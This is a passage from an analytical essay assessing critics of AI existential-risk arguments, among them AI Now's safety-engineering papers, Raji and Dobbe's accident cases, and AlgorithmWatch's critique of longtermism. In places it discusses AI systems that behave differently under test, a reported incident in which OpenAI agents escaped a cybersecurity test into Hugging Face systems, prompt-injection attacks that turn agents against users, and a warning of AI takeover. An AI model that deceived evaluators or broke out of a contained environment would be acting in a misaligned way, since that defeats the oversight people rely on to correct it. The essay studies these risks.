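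One objection is that researchers should write a better definition of AGI. The paper admits that it cannot rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps, but argues that AGI's appeal is its single unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals, and that the word now stirs up hype however carefully anyone defines it.

This is persuasive as advice to researchers, but it has little bearing on how likely catastrophe is, because companies may build very capable planning systems whether or not AGI was a sensible goal.

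### The record to December 2026

Eighteen months after *Artificial Power* appeared, the claim that AI cannot create has failed. The clearest evidence is in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that had no answer to copy. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic problem in logic, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis, and its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

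Like most proofs by people, these proofs recombine existing mathematics, and a defender of AI Now could call them remixes for that reason. But if "remix" covers a solution that specialists had failed to find for decades, the word no longer describes a limit on what AI can do. FrontierMath does test only closed-ended questions, as AI Now said, but AI Now was wrong to take this as a sign that the models' abilities were equally narrow.

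The octopus prediction has failed for the same reason, though Bender and Koller's thesis may still be true of the systems they wrote about, which learn only from the form of text. Developers now also train models on images and on feedback about whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so the thesis no longer describes the systems people are worried about.

AI does much of the software work at the companies that develop it. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Models also often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, which requires planning and recovering from their own mistakes.

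AI research is the most important case, since a system that improves AI could speed up everything else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the dispute over whether scaling is enough arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. It describes an especially strong sceptical view, that current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. The evidence now leans against this view. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

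But AI is still a poor judge of research. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in *TASTE* (August 2026). The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, none did clearly better than chance. These results are better evidence than the AAAI survey for doubting that AI can run a research programme alone.

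Read literally, the view held by 76% of that survey's respondents remains unsettled. Respondents were judging whether scaling up the approaches of 2024 and 2025 would yield AGI, and the systems of 2026 are not just scaled-up versions of those approaches. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan writes that recent gains in capability have come more from better algorithms than from greater computing power. The respondents may therefore have been right about scaling. But AI Now used their answer to suggest that AGI was distant, which does not follow if companies can change their methods as they go.

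Some doubts about current AI have held up better. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) points out that people can learn from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data and expensive computing. This difference from human intelligence remains, but it limits capability only if the data or the money runs out. AI Now's scepticism about economic promises has also held up. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

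The record makes Carlsmith's timelines premise considerably more likely than it looked in June 2025. Scientific research is one of his examples of a task that brings power, and AI now outperforms the best humans at parts of it. His later premises need other evidence, including evidence about how such systems behave. AI Now's section contains no objection to those premises.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

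AI Now's political objection begins with the people who promise AGI, and its examples here are good. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate harm from data centres by saying that people would not organise themselves to solve climate change anyway. AI Now interprets this as meaning that AGI has the best chance of solving it. Companies can also use the promise of AGI as an excuse, each saying that another will build it if they do not, and governments can use it as a reason to delay regulating the systems already in use. The promise cannot be proved false, because AGI is always described as still to come.

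AI Now extends the objection to people who warn about AGI. It says they have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI systems seem all-powerful "when in reality they're flawed". It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. By this argument, warning that AI is dangerous also makes it seem impressive, and so more attractive to customers and investors.

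The evidence for this is thin. AI Now cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton explains his fears, and OpenAI's 2015 founding statement, which said human-level AI could bring enormous benefit or enormous damage. The statement does show a company using danger to convey importance, but neither source shows that anyone invested in AI or adopted it as a result. A footnote on another point contains a better example, a newspaper report that the start-up Safe Superintelligence was valued at $30 billion within a year of its founder leaving OpenAI. But investors may have been paying for the founder's reputation and the hope of superintelligence, with the promise of safety adding little.

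AI Now does not mention that the AAAI report raises a doubt about this claim. The report's chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, says one can reasonably wonder whether companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity. Russell has long warned of that danger, so he is not neutral. But the chapter also accepts that a belief in inevitability could prevent any effective response, which is close to AI Now's complaint.

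An experiment could partly settle whether warnings about extinction work as advertising for AI. Hoes and Gilardi gave people headlines about extinction and measured their worries. Researchers could repeat the design with managers or investors and ask what they would pay for an AI product. If the warnings do work as advertising, people who read them should offer more than people who don't. A study of actual investment would have to separate the effect of warnings from that of new models, since both often appear in the same months.

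AI Now's second charge is that warnings feed an arms race by suggesting that the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China, and it cites increasingly aggressive export controls. But Washington announced its first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023, and justified them mainly by China's military use of the technology. AI Now's own historical example also shows that governments can want to win a technology race without a theory of existential risk. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of anxiety about Japan. Warnings may have strengthened later controls, which researchers could check by reading what officials wrote when they drafted them. If the officials mostly discussed missiles and surveillance, fear of losing control of AI had little influence.

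AI Now also says that the warnings have reduced the policy debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. The American state committees described earlier are a counterexample, since their reports covered a wide range of risks and none of them discussed AI pursuing its own goals.

The last part of AI Now's objection is that if AGI is about to transform everything, the people who build it start to look like authorities on medicine, schools and work. AI Now wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and supports parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. To show what can go wrong without specialist knowledge, it cites a paper in *Nature* that announced more than forty new materials from an automated laboratory. Two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work. The example makes a good case for consulting chemists, but it does not show that warnings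 about AI took authority away from them. Showing that would require comparing who sat on government panels and hospital committees before and after the warnings spread.

This concern applies even if AGI is not a myth. If hype leads a hospital to buy a useless system, the hospital can eventually stop using it, and its nurses will have been proved right. If the system diagnoses patients better than the staff do, managers will have a stronger argument for leaving the nurses out, although the nurses may still be the only people who notice that it sends patients home when nobody there can look after them.

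## Safety engineering by foundation-funded researchers

Other AI Now researchers have made a more technical case than *Artificial Power* does. They draw on safety engineering, which engineers use to decide whether a reactor or an aircraft is safe enough to operate. They mainly object to how AI developers define and measure danger, though one of them also dismisses warnings of extinction.

### Accidents that involve more than software

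*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an influential list of research problems that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped to write. It covers accidents, in which designers have an objective in mind but the system they deploy does something harmful and unexpected, and it sorts the problems by where the technical design goes wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of these problems with real incidents.

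Safe exploration means keeping a system from doing harm while it is still learning. Driverless cars in development do some of this learning on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of their drivers but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but investigators found that he relied on it too heavily and that the car had no effective way to keep him engaged.

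The second problem is avoiding negative side effects, the harm a system does while pursuing its goal. Raji and Dobbe's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a lawsuit. Netflix got the accuracy it wanted, so a definition of accidents based on the designer's intentions misses this harm. Raji and Dobbe also count harms from building a system, such as exploiting the people who label its data.

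Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records from the developers, who used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Raji and Dobbe say that Watson could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They give this as a reason the programme closed, but they date the breakthrough to 2018 and their source for the closure to 2017, so the reliance on substitute data is a better explanation.

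Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone. The failures arise in a system that includes software, its users, managers and the institutions around them. Four chosen cases cannot show how common this is, and in both crashes the software failed too. If the Uber car had recognised the pedestrian, the driver's phone might not have mattered. But the cases do show that a safeguard can fail to protect people even when it works as designed.

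That bears on Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, high-impact failures and disempowerment. He hopes people will catch and correct misbehaving systems, which requires somebody to watch them and be ready to act. Uber's managers had the means to watch but seldom used them. If AI developers behave similarly, both premises become more likely. Raji and Dobbe say less about the third premise, alignment difficulty, partly because they leave out reward hacking, another problem on the 2016 list, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

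These researchers challenge the methods behind the risk argument but do not dispute that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They argue that researchers should validate safety problems against real cases, because a speculative model "can only go so far". This is good advice for driverless cars, which crash often enough to study. But nobody can validate a permanent loss of control this way beforehand, so researchers have to rely on near misses and experiments with weaker systems.

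Although the paper appeared online in January 2024, its references suggest that Raji and Dobbe wrote it around 2020. They were then at AI Now, which was still part of New York University. Dobbe (2025) recalls being one of the institute's first postdoctoral researchers, before moving to Delft University of Technology, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The institute's early donors included foundations and technology companies, so it is not clear who funded this paper.

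### Hazards, thresholds and safety cases

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, is a safety engineer who previously worked at OpenAI. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) describes how Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues assessed the risks of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. In March 2023, while at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI researchers were borrowing the terms of safety engineering without their meaning.

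A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a driverless car getting too close to the vehicle in front. Its risk depends on how likely the hazard is and how severe the harm would be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the amount of risk a society will accept, and a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act. Engineers add safety functions, such as automatic braking, to bring the risk below the threshold.

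Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that engineers have made a system safe. Engineers often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. For example, a car may have a sound safety case for motorways in clear weather but none for city streets in snow.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, say that AI developers have changed these terms in ways that make their products look safer than they are:

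- "Safety" has come to mean alignment. To an engineer, a system that does exactly what its developer intended can still be unsafe, because the intended behaviour may hurt somebody.
- Google DeepMind uses a "safety case" to help set its targets. An engineer uses one to show that a system meets a threshold that already exists.
- "Red-teaming" in computer security means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful answers, which is closer to stress testing.

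The criticism of alignment is correct in that an aligned weapon may be very dangerous to the people it is aimed at, but misalignment is still a hazard. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a system's resistance to being switched off meets that definition. Engineers would need to estimate its probability and severity, as they would for any other hazard.

Khlaaf and Myers West's political objection is that technologists use an arms race with China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify putting unreliable AI into weapons and critical infrastructure. This objection fits some company leaders better than it fits other people who fear extinction. The researchers cite a newspaper article Amodei co-wrote on keeping America's lead in AI, and Anthropic does sell to governments. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, used its warning to ask for a pause.

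### A reactor limit and a capability threshold

For an example of a proper threshold, Khlaaf and Myers West turn to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the numerical study of risk. He proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to an annual risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000. His much stricter design target was 1 in 100 million, or 0.01 deaths a year per million people. (The passage they quote gives 0.1, which is a slip.)

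Suppose that a reactor loses its normal cooling once in a hundred years, and that without a backup each loss would give a particular neighbour a 1 in 10 chance of dying. These figures are invented, but the calculation is a standard one:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 a year

The backup must cut this risk tenfold to meet Starr's upper limit, and by a factor of 100,000 to meet his design target. Engineers therefore have to demonstrate that it fails in no more than one emergency in ten for the limit, or one in 100,000 for the target. The stricter requirement is at the very top of level 4, the highest of the four "safety integrity levels" that engineers use to grade such equipment.

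Anthropic's thresholds, by contrast, depend on what a model can do, such as help someone produce a chemical or biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic began recommending in 2026 that developers whose models reach certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic commits to some protections regardless of what competitors do, including ones against weapons misuse, but it makes no such commitment to follow this recommendation.

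Turning such a threshold into a risk threshold takes several more numbers. If N people a year try to cause a disaster, a model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, and a success kills D people, the expected number of extra deaths a year is:

N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

A capability test mainly addresses the middle term, the increase in an attempt's chance of success. If there were ten attempts a year, the model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and each success killed a million people, the model would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year. Averaged over eight billion people, that is an annual risk of about 1 in 800,000 per person, which is well within Starr's upper limit but about 125 times his design target. The phrase "significantly more likely" does not establish whether that risk is acceptable.

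Starr's upper limit alone would be a poor standard for disasters of this kind, because it would permit 800,000 deaths a year if applied to everyone in the world. Engineers therefore also consider societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable. Following Starr, they hold that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept. AI companies do both. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying that the change would better track the threat it was concerned about. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July. The changes may have been improvements, but the company was rewriting a standard that it had to meet. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible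 Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers can catch errors, but they do not give the public a say in how much risk to accept.

Governments can also weaken their safety thresholds. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe how AI's demand for electricity has increased pressure on nuclear regulators. In May 2025 the White House ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the rule that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra, who advises AI Now, and Khlaaf blame competition with China and AI companies' demand for power, and their account gives little reason to blame people who warn about extinction.

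Starr's limits can also be applied to forecasts of AI catastrophe, which Khlaaf and Myers West do not do. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 comes to about 0.1% a year if spread evenly from 2021. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's annual risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times Starr's upper limit. The superforecasters' 1% would still be about twice the limit. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's catastrophe need not kill anybody, but even a sceptical estimate would be far too high for a nuclear plant.

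Khlaaf would object that these estimates rest on hypothetical scenarios. That is a reason not to certify anything with them, but it doesn't justify assuming that the true risk is below the limit, because safety engineering requires the builder to prove that it is.

### Systems that behave differently under test

People worried about existential risk argue that an AI system's record of failures may not predict its later behaviour. Suppose a system passes 30,000 tests in a row. If it failed at random once in 10,000 uses, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so engineers could be fairly confident that its true failure rate was lower. But the calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way after the tests, and a misaligned system that recognised them might not.

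Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while one was running. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, which worked because the software was not designed to hide emissions outside the laboratory. An AI system waiting for a good opportunity to gain power might also behave well in ordinary use, so observing it there might not reveal the problem.

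Khlaaf had already accepted part of this reply in 2023. She explained that a pump may wear out at a measurable rate, but software fails because of its design and will fail again whenever the same conditions return, so engineers learn little about it by counting random failures. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers design how a model learns, not what it learns. She conceded that engineers could not quantify the failures of such models as they do for control equipment, and that many of their usual techniques did not transfer.

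This concession complicates the 2025 paper's criticism that developers make safety claims without numerical thresholds, because a threshold is of limited use if nobody can show that a model meets it. Together, though, the two positions support an argument against deployment. If engineers cannot show that a model is safe enough to help choose military targets, the army should not use it for that. Gebru and Torres reach a similar conclusion about systems with no defined range of uses.

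Safety engineers can also work out how accidents might happen, which is better than waiting for them. In 1975 an American study, WASH-1400, estimated how often nuclear reactors would suffer severe accidents by identifying the sequences of smaller failures that could cause them. The study had serious gaps, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and regulators had moved away from it by 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in a type of accident that the study had ranked among the most probable. Faulty equipment started the accident, and operators who misunderstood the situation shut off their most important safety system. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how the accident revived this kind of analysis and led engineers to take human error more seriously.

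AI developers could apply the same approach to deception. They could treat a model behaving differently once deployed as a hazard, trace what would have to go wrong for that to do great damage, and add independent barriers that would limit what the model could reach, whatever its objectives.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Khlaaf told *TIME* that the test environment was not truly sealed because OpenAI had let the models connect to a service for downloading software. In coverage listed by AI Now Institute, she also attributed the incident to a task with "poor parameters" and rejected the idea that the AI had acted without human control. In September she told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face's data.

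She is probably right about the security, but bad security explains only how the agents got out. A full account must also explain why they used the opening. Carlsmith's alignment premise concerns problems such as systems pursuing a badly specified task by means their developers did not intend. The incident also counts against relying on barriers, since one of the world's leading AI companies failed to build an adequate one. Better engineering would make his fourth premise less likely if companies did it and the barriers held against more capable systems.

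Khlaaf also answers that claims of extinction are unscientific. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told CNN in September 2026, according to AI Now Institute. Her objection is fair when someone treats bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment and good behaviour as evidence of deception, because no test could change their mind. But parts of the claim are testable. Researchers can give a model the same task with and without signs that someone is watching, or examine its internals for evidence that it recognises a test. A clean result would not rule out deception by a later model, but it should make a reasonable person somewhat less worried about the model tested.

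### Where Khlaaf disputes the premises

Most of Khlaaf's published work is about measurement and governance, and much of it would be useful to someone who accepted the whole risk argument. She also disputes some of the argument's premises. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she called the risk of AGI arising imminently from current language models "hypothetical and unproven". This is a limited objection to the timelines premise, because Carlsmith's argument covers the period to 2070 and does not require language models.

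Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger objection in the 2025 paper, where they state that deep neural networks, the basis of today's models, cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from. If that were generally true, an APS system built from such networks would fail in any unfamiliar situation, and both the timelines and the disempowerment premises would be much less likely. AI's mathematical results of 2026 contradict the claim as a general limit. They apply it to the confusion of war, where it remains a sensible warning about reliability, because a system that is brilliant at mathematics can still misidentify a target.

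Khlaaf's recent statements are more dismissive. In September 2026 she told *Nature* that AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings concerned her far more than threats to humanity, which she called "fear-mongering". The comparison is an objection about priorities, but calling the threats fear-mongering also implies that they are improbable, which her work on thresholds does not establish. She is closer to her opponents on regulation. In an article for *Nature* the same month, she argued that AI companies need independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as in aviation and banking.

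Foundation funding cannot explain the origin of her main technical argument. She had already separated safety from alignment, criticised AI's use of "red-teaming" and called for assessments of specific uses while working for a private security company. By the time of the 2025 paper, she was at AI Now and foundations were paying for her work. The arms race and the undemocratic choice of thresholds are much more prominent in that paper than in her 2023 report. MacArthur's $2 million for national security work arrived in February 2026, ten months after the 2025 paper, so it could have supported only her later projects.

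### Agents and targeting in 2026

AI Now published two such projects in July 2026. In *Double Agents*, Khlaaf and her colleague Boyan Milanov examined AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that check other people's software for security flaws. They found that an attacker could turn the agents against their users, because the underlying models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions. AI Now concluded that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard because people under time pressure stop checking. The Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot was an earlier example of human oversight failing.

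Because this finding concerns attackers, it is mainly evidence that people could deliberately cause harm with AI, a danger Carlsmith's argument leaves out. But it also weakens his hope of correction, because if a stranger can redirect an agent with access to a power grid, the operators do not fully control it, whatever its own objectives. Anyone worried about existential risk could support AI Now's recommendation to keep such agents away from critical infrastructure.

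The other project, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, is a visual account of how armed forces use AI. The AI Now Institute made it with Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. In an interview about the project, Khlaaf described military targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If four such algorithms are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. Khlaaf added that people tend to accept a recommendation without checking the evidence behind it.

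Khlaaf and Myers West call the consequences of military AI "existential risks that are very real and present". The deaths are real, but calling them existential stretches a technical term, much as they accuse AI developers of doing. A faulty targeting system can kill thousands of civilians without threatening humanity's survival, and the case for keeping it out of a war does not depend on such a threat.

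## AlgorithmWatch's case against longtermist priorities

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, studies how companies and governments use automated decisions, for example in credit checks and visa applications. It objects more to longtermist moral reasoning than to AI companies' claims. In the September 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI "as the sole focus". They accuse longtermists and effective altruists of technological determinism, false precision and an illusion of neutrality.

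### Who pays for AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch has only a weak link to the American foundations. Its *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) shows income of about €2 million, nearly all from grants. According to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*, four funders each supplied more than 10% of the 2025 budget: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, Schöpflin Stiftung and a German federal ministry. Neither document lists Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network or Luminate as a donor, although a small grant might not appear in them.

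Some American money probably reached AlgorithmWatch through the European AI & Society Fund, which pools donations from foundations and makes its own grants. The fund's *Annual Report* (2021), published under its earlier name, European AI Fund, lists ten backers, including Ford, Luminate and Open Society. Luminate later gave another $1 million, as the fund announced in *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*. AI Collaborative, an initiative of the Omidyar Group, also supports the fund, according to *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

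The fund gave AlgorithmWatch €130,000 for 2021 and 2022, and then €165,607 for work until December 2025. Even if AlgorithmWatch spent the whole second grant in 2025, the grant made up only about 8% of its income that year, and any one backer's share was smaller. AlgorithmWatch is not among the grantees whose funding was renewed for 2026 and 2027. Open Society has a closer connection, since it helped pay for an earlier AlgorithmWatch report on automated decisions, according to the news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

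The fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) says that part of the second grant was for journalism to "question the AI hype". This is close to the subject of the position paper, though the description does not mention existential risk. The fund's earlier review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), which Loi and colleagues cite, did mention it, saying that Silicon Valley money had flooded into effective altruism and "helped drive the AI existential risk narrative". That criticism is blunter than anything in the Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar announcements, though it is only about who paid to spread the warnings.

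### Determinism

Loi and colleagues accuse leading figures in AI of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a path people cannot change. They say these figures treat AGI as certain to arrive and plan everything else around it. Governments then ask how to align a superintelligence when they should first ask whether anyone should build one. A similar complaint applies to optimists who expect AI to solve the climate problem by delivering fusion power. Fusion may come too late, and it would not reduce the water that data centres use.

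This is a fair criticism of Sam Altman, who said in early 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. It fits the paper's other examples less well. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI more or less stop. They may be wrong about the trends, but predicting what will happen without intervention does not imply that intervention is impossible. A footnote lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist but cites an article in which he called for shutting AI development down.

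Carlsmith gave his first two premises together only a 52% chance, so he was not a determinist either. Loi and colleagues call the assumption that AGI will exist "non-evidence-based", but they give no evidence that progress will stall. Their criticism is useful advice about how to discuss policy, but it does not weaken the timelines premise.

### The 1% calculation

Loi and colleagues begin their charge of false precision with the source of the probabilities. They say that expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, ideally uses frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas estimates about AGI are personal judgments. They are right about the estimates, and they note that Carlsmith himself called his "highly-unstable". But the theory does not require frequencies. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave it a foundation in personal degrees of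 belief, and anyone making a decision about something that has never happened has to rely on such beliefs.

Their main target is what longtermists do with the number. The expected value of an outcome is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose that 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A 1% chance of extinction then costs a trillion expected lives:

0.01 × 100,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000,000

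Only about eight billion people are alive today, so no harm confined to the present can compare with extinction. By this reasoning, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million is worth as much as saving a million people for certain. A government that followed it strictly could ignore a famine to fund a project that would almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many find it as disturbing as Loi and colleagues do.

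The risk argument doesn't need this calculation. With future generations left out entirely, a 1% chance of extinction still means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

However, this figure measures the size of the danger, and a foundation deciding what to fund needs to know how much of that danger its money would remove. The far future matters much more for answering that question. The table uses the same invented figure of 100 trillion future people.

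| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented among people alive now | Expected future lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million |

A project that lowered existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would be an excellent use of money even if it counted only the benefit to people alive today. It would still compete for funding with work such as malaria prevention, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year and health workers know how to prevent many of those deaths. A project that lowered the risk by one in 100 million would be hard to justify without counting the far future. AlgorithmWatch's objection is therefore strong against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but much weaker against someone who thinks the risk is at least 1% and that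 people can reduce it.

Carlsmith's first five premises also do not rely on the calculation. The value of the future matters only for the last premise and for how much anyone should spend to prevent a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues do not discuss the premises.

### A warning about the next three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that an American president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person facing the US military. His warning concerns the next few years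 rather than distant generations, and he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Suppose that he is ten times too high, and that a takeover would kill one person in ten:

0.01 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

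Eight million expected deaths within a year would be an emergency for any government, whatever its view of longtermism. A sceptic can reply that 1% is still far too high, but that reply needs a reason to doubt one of the premises, and AlgorithmWatch's paper does not supply one. (It appeared 14 months before the lectures.)

Christiano's advice also weakens the paper's political objection that longtermists conveniently choose risks that do not threaten profits. Loi and colleagues argue that companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and that profits no longer matter if it does not. This leaves out what happens if people act on the warning. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A company that did so while its rivals carried on could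 lose customers within months.

The paper's best evidence of influence is that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Europeans who worry about lobbying have good reason to find this troubling. The placement shows that a funder of work on existential risk gained access to a senator's office, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or whether Heinrich changed his mind.

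### Rights and numbers

The charge of an illusion of neutrality is the most philosophical of the three. Loi and colleagues argue that a framework that puts extinction first favours whatever is easy to count, even though it seems neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. In their view, dignity and justice lose their weight only because, unlike trillions of future lives, they do not fit into a formula. The paper refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that rights are side-constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

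This is a serious objection to treating expected value as the whole of ethics. It would matter a lot if, for instance, somebody proposed permanent surveillance of every programmer to slightly reduce the chance of extinction. Counting lives might favour the plan, but someone who believes in side-constraints could reject it without calculating its expected value.

However, a side-constraint limits how a catastrophe may be prevented without making the catastrophe less important. People who put rights first have their own reason to worry about existential risk. A company that builds a system exposing everyone alive to a 1% chance of being killed, without asking them, arguably wrongs each of them. Permanent disempowerment would also end the democratic self-government that AlgorithmWatch wants to protect. Its "rights-first" approach could therefore support strict limits on dangerous AI without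 appealing to the interests of trillions of future people.

Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, and they say that caring about the future does not require the mathematics they dislike. They reject the strong view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, which is how they define longtermism. Their alternative includes assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights, research on chatbots that misinform voters, and investigations of data centres and of the people who train AI. They also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". None of the projects they list is about losing control of AI, though they say the list is incomplete.

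### Whether dialogue is possible

Loi and colleagues claim that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist frameworks dominate. They argue that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without giving up the method that makes them longtermists. This is largely true of someone who accepts the 1% calculation in its strongest form, because on that calculation no amount of harm from biased hiring software outweighs a trillion lives.

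People can cooperate without ranking problems in the same order. The DAIR authors and the Future of Life Institute both wanted watermarks on synthetic media in 2023, for different reasons. AlgorithmWatch and people who fear an AI takeover soon, as Christiano does, don't have to settle the value of the far future before discussing how likely a takeover is and what a government should do about it.

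Even a strict longtermist has a reason to consider AlgorithmWatch's objections, because present harms can have very long effects. For example, according to a footnote in AlgorithmWatch's paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse count dictatorships that rely on AI among the great challenges ahead but ignore environmental damage. This is a disagreement about which challenges to include, and discussion can settle it.

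### Collapse without a takeover

Loi and colleagues also propose a route to disaster other than misaligned AI, which they call "a comparably plausible pathway" to the collapse of civilisation. In their account, violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity then cannot deal with existential threats. They suspect that longtermists neglect this route because shorter causal chains are easier to model, though they admit that this would need to be tested. Carlsmith's argument about misaligned AI, however, has six steps, so it is not a short chain.

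"Comparably plausible" is itself a comparison of probabilities for events that have never happened. Rights violations already occur, so the scenario requires four more things: democracy must erode, coordination must fail, a grave threat must arise in the meantime, and the result must be permanent. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%, close to Carlsmith's original figure. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of all four is 0.16%. The paper gives no grounds for choosing between these estimates, and by its reasoning both are presumably falsely precise.

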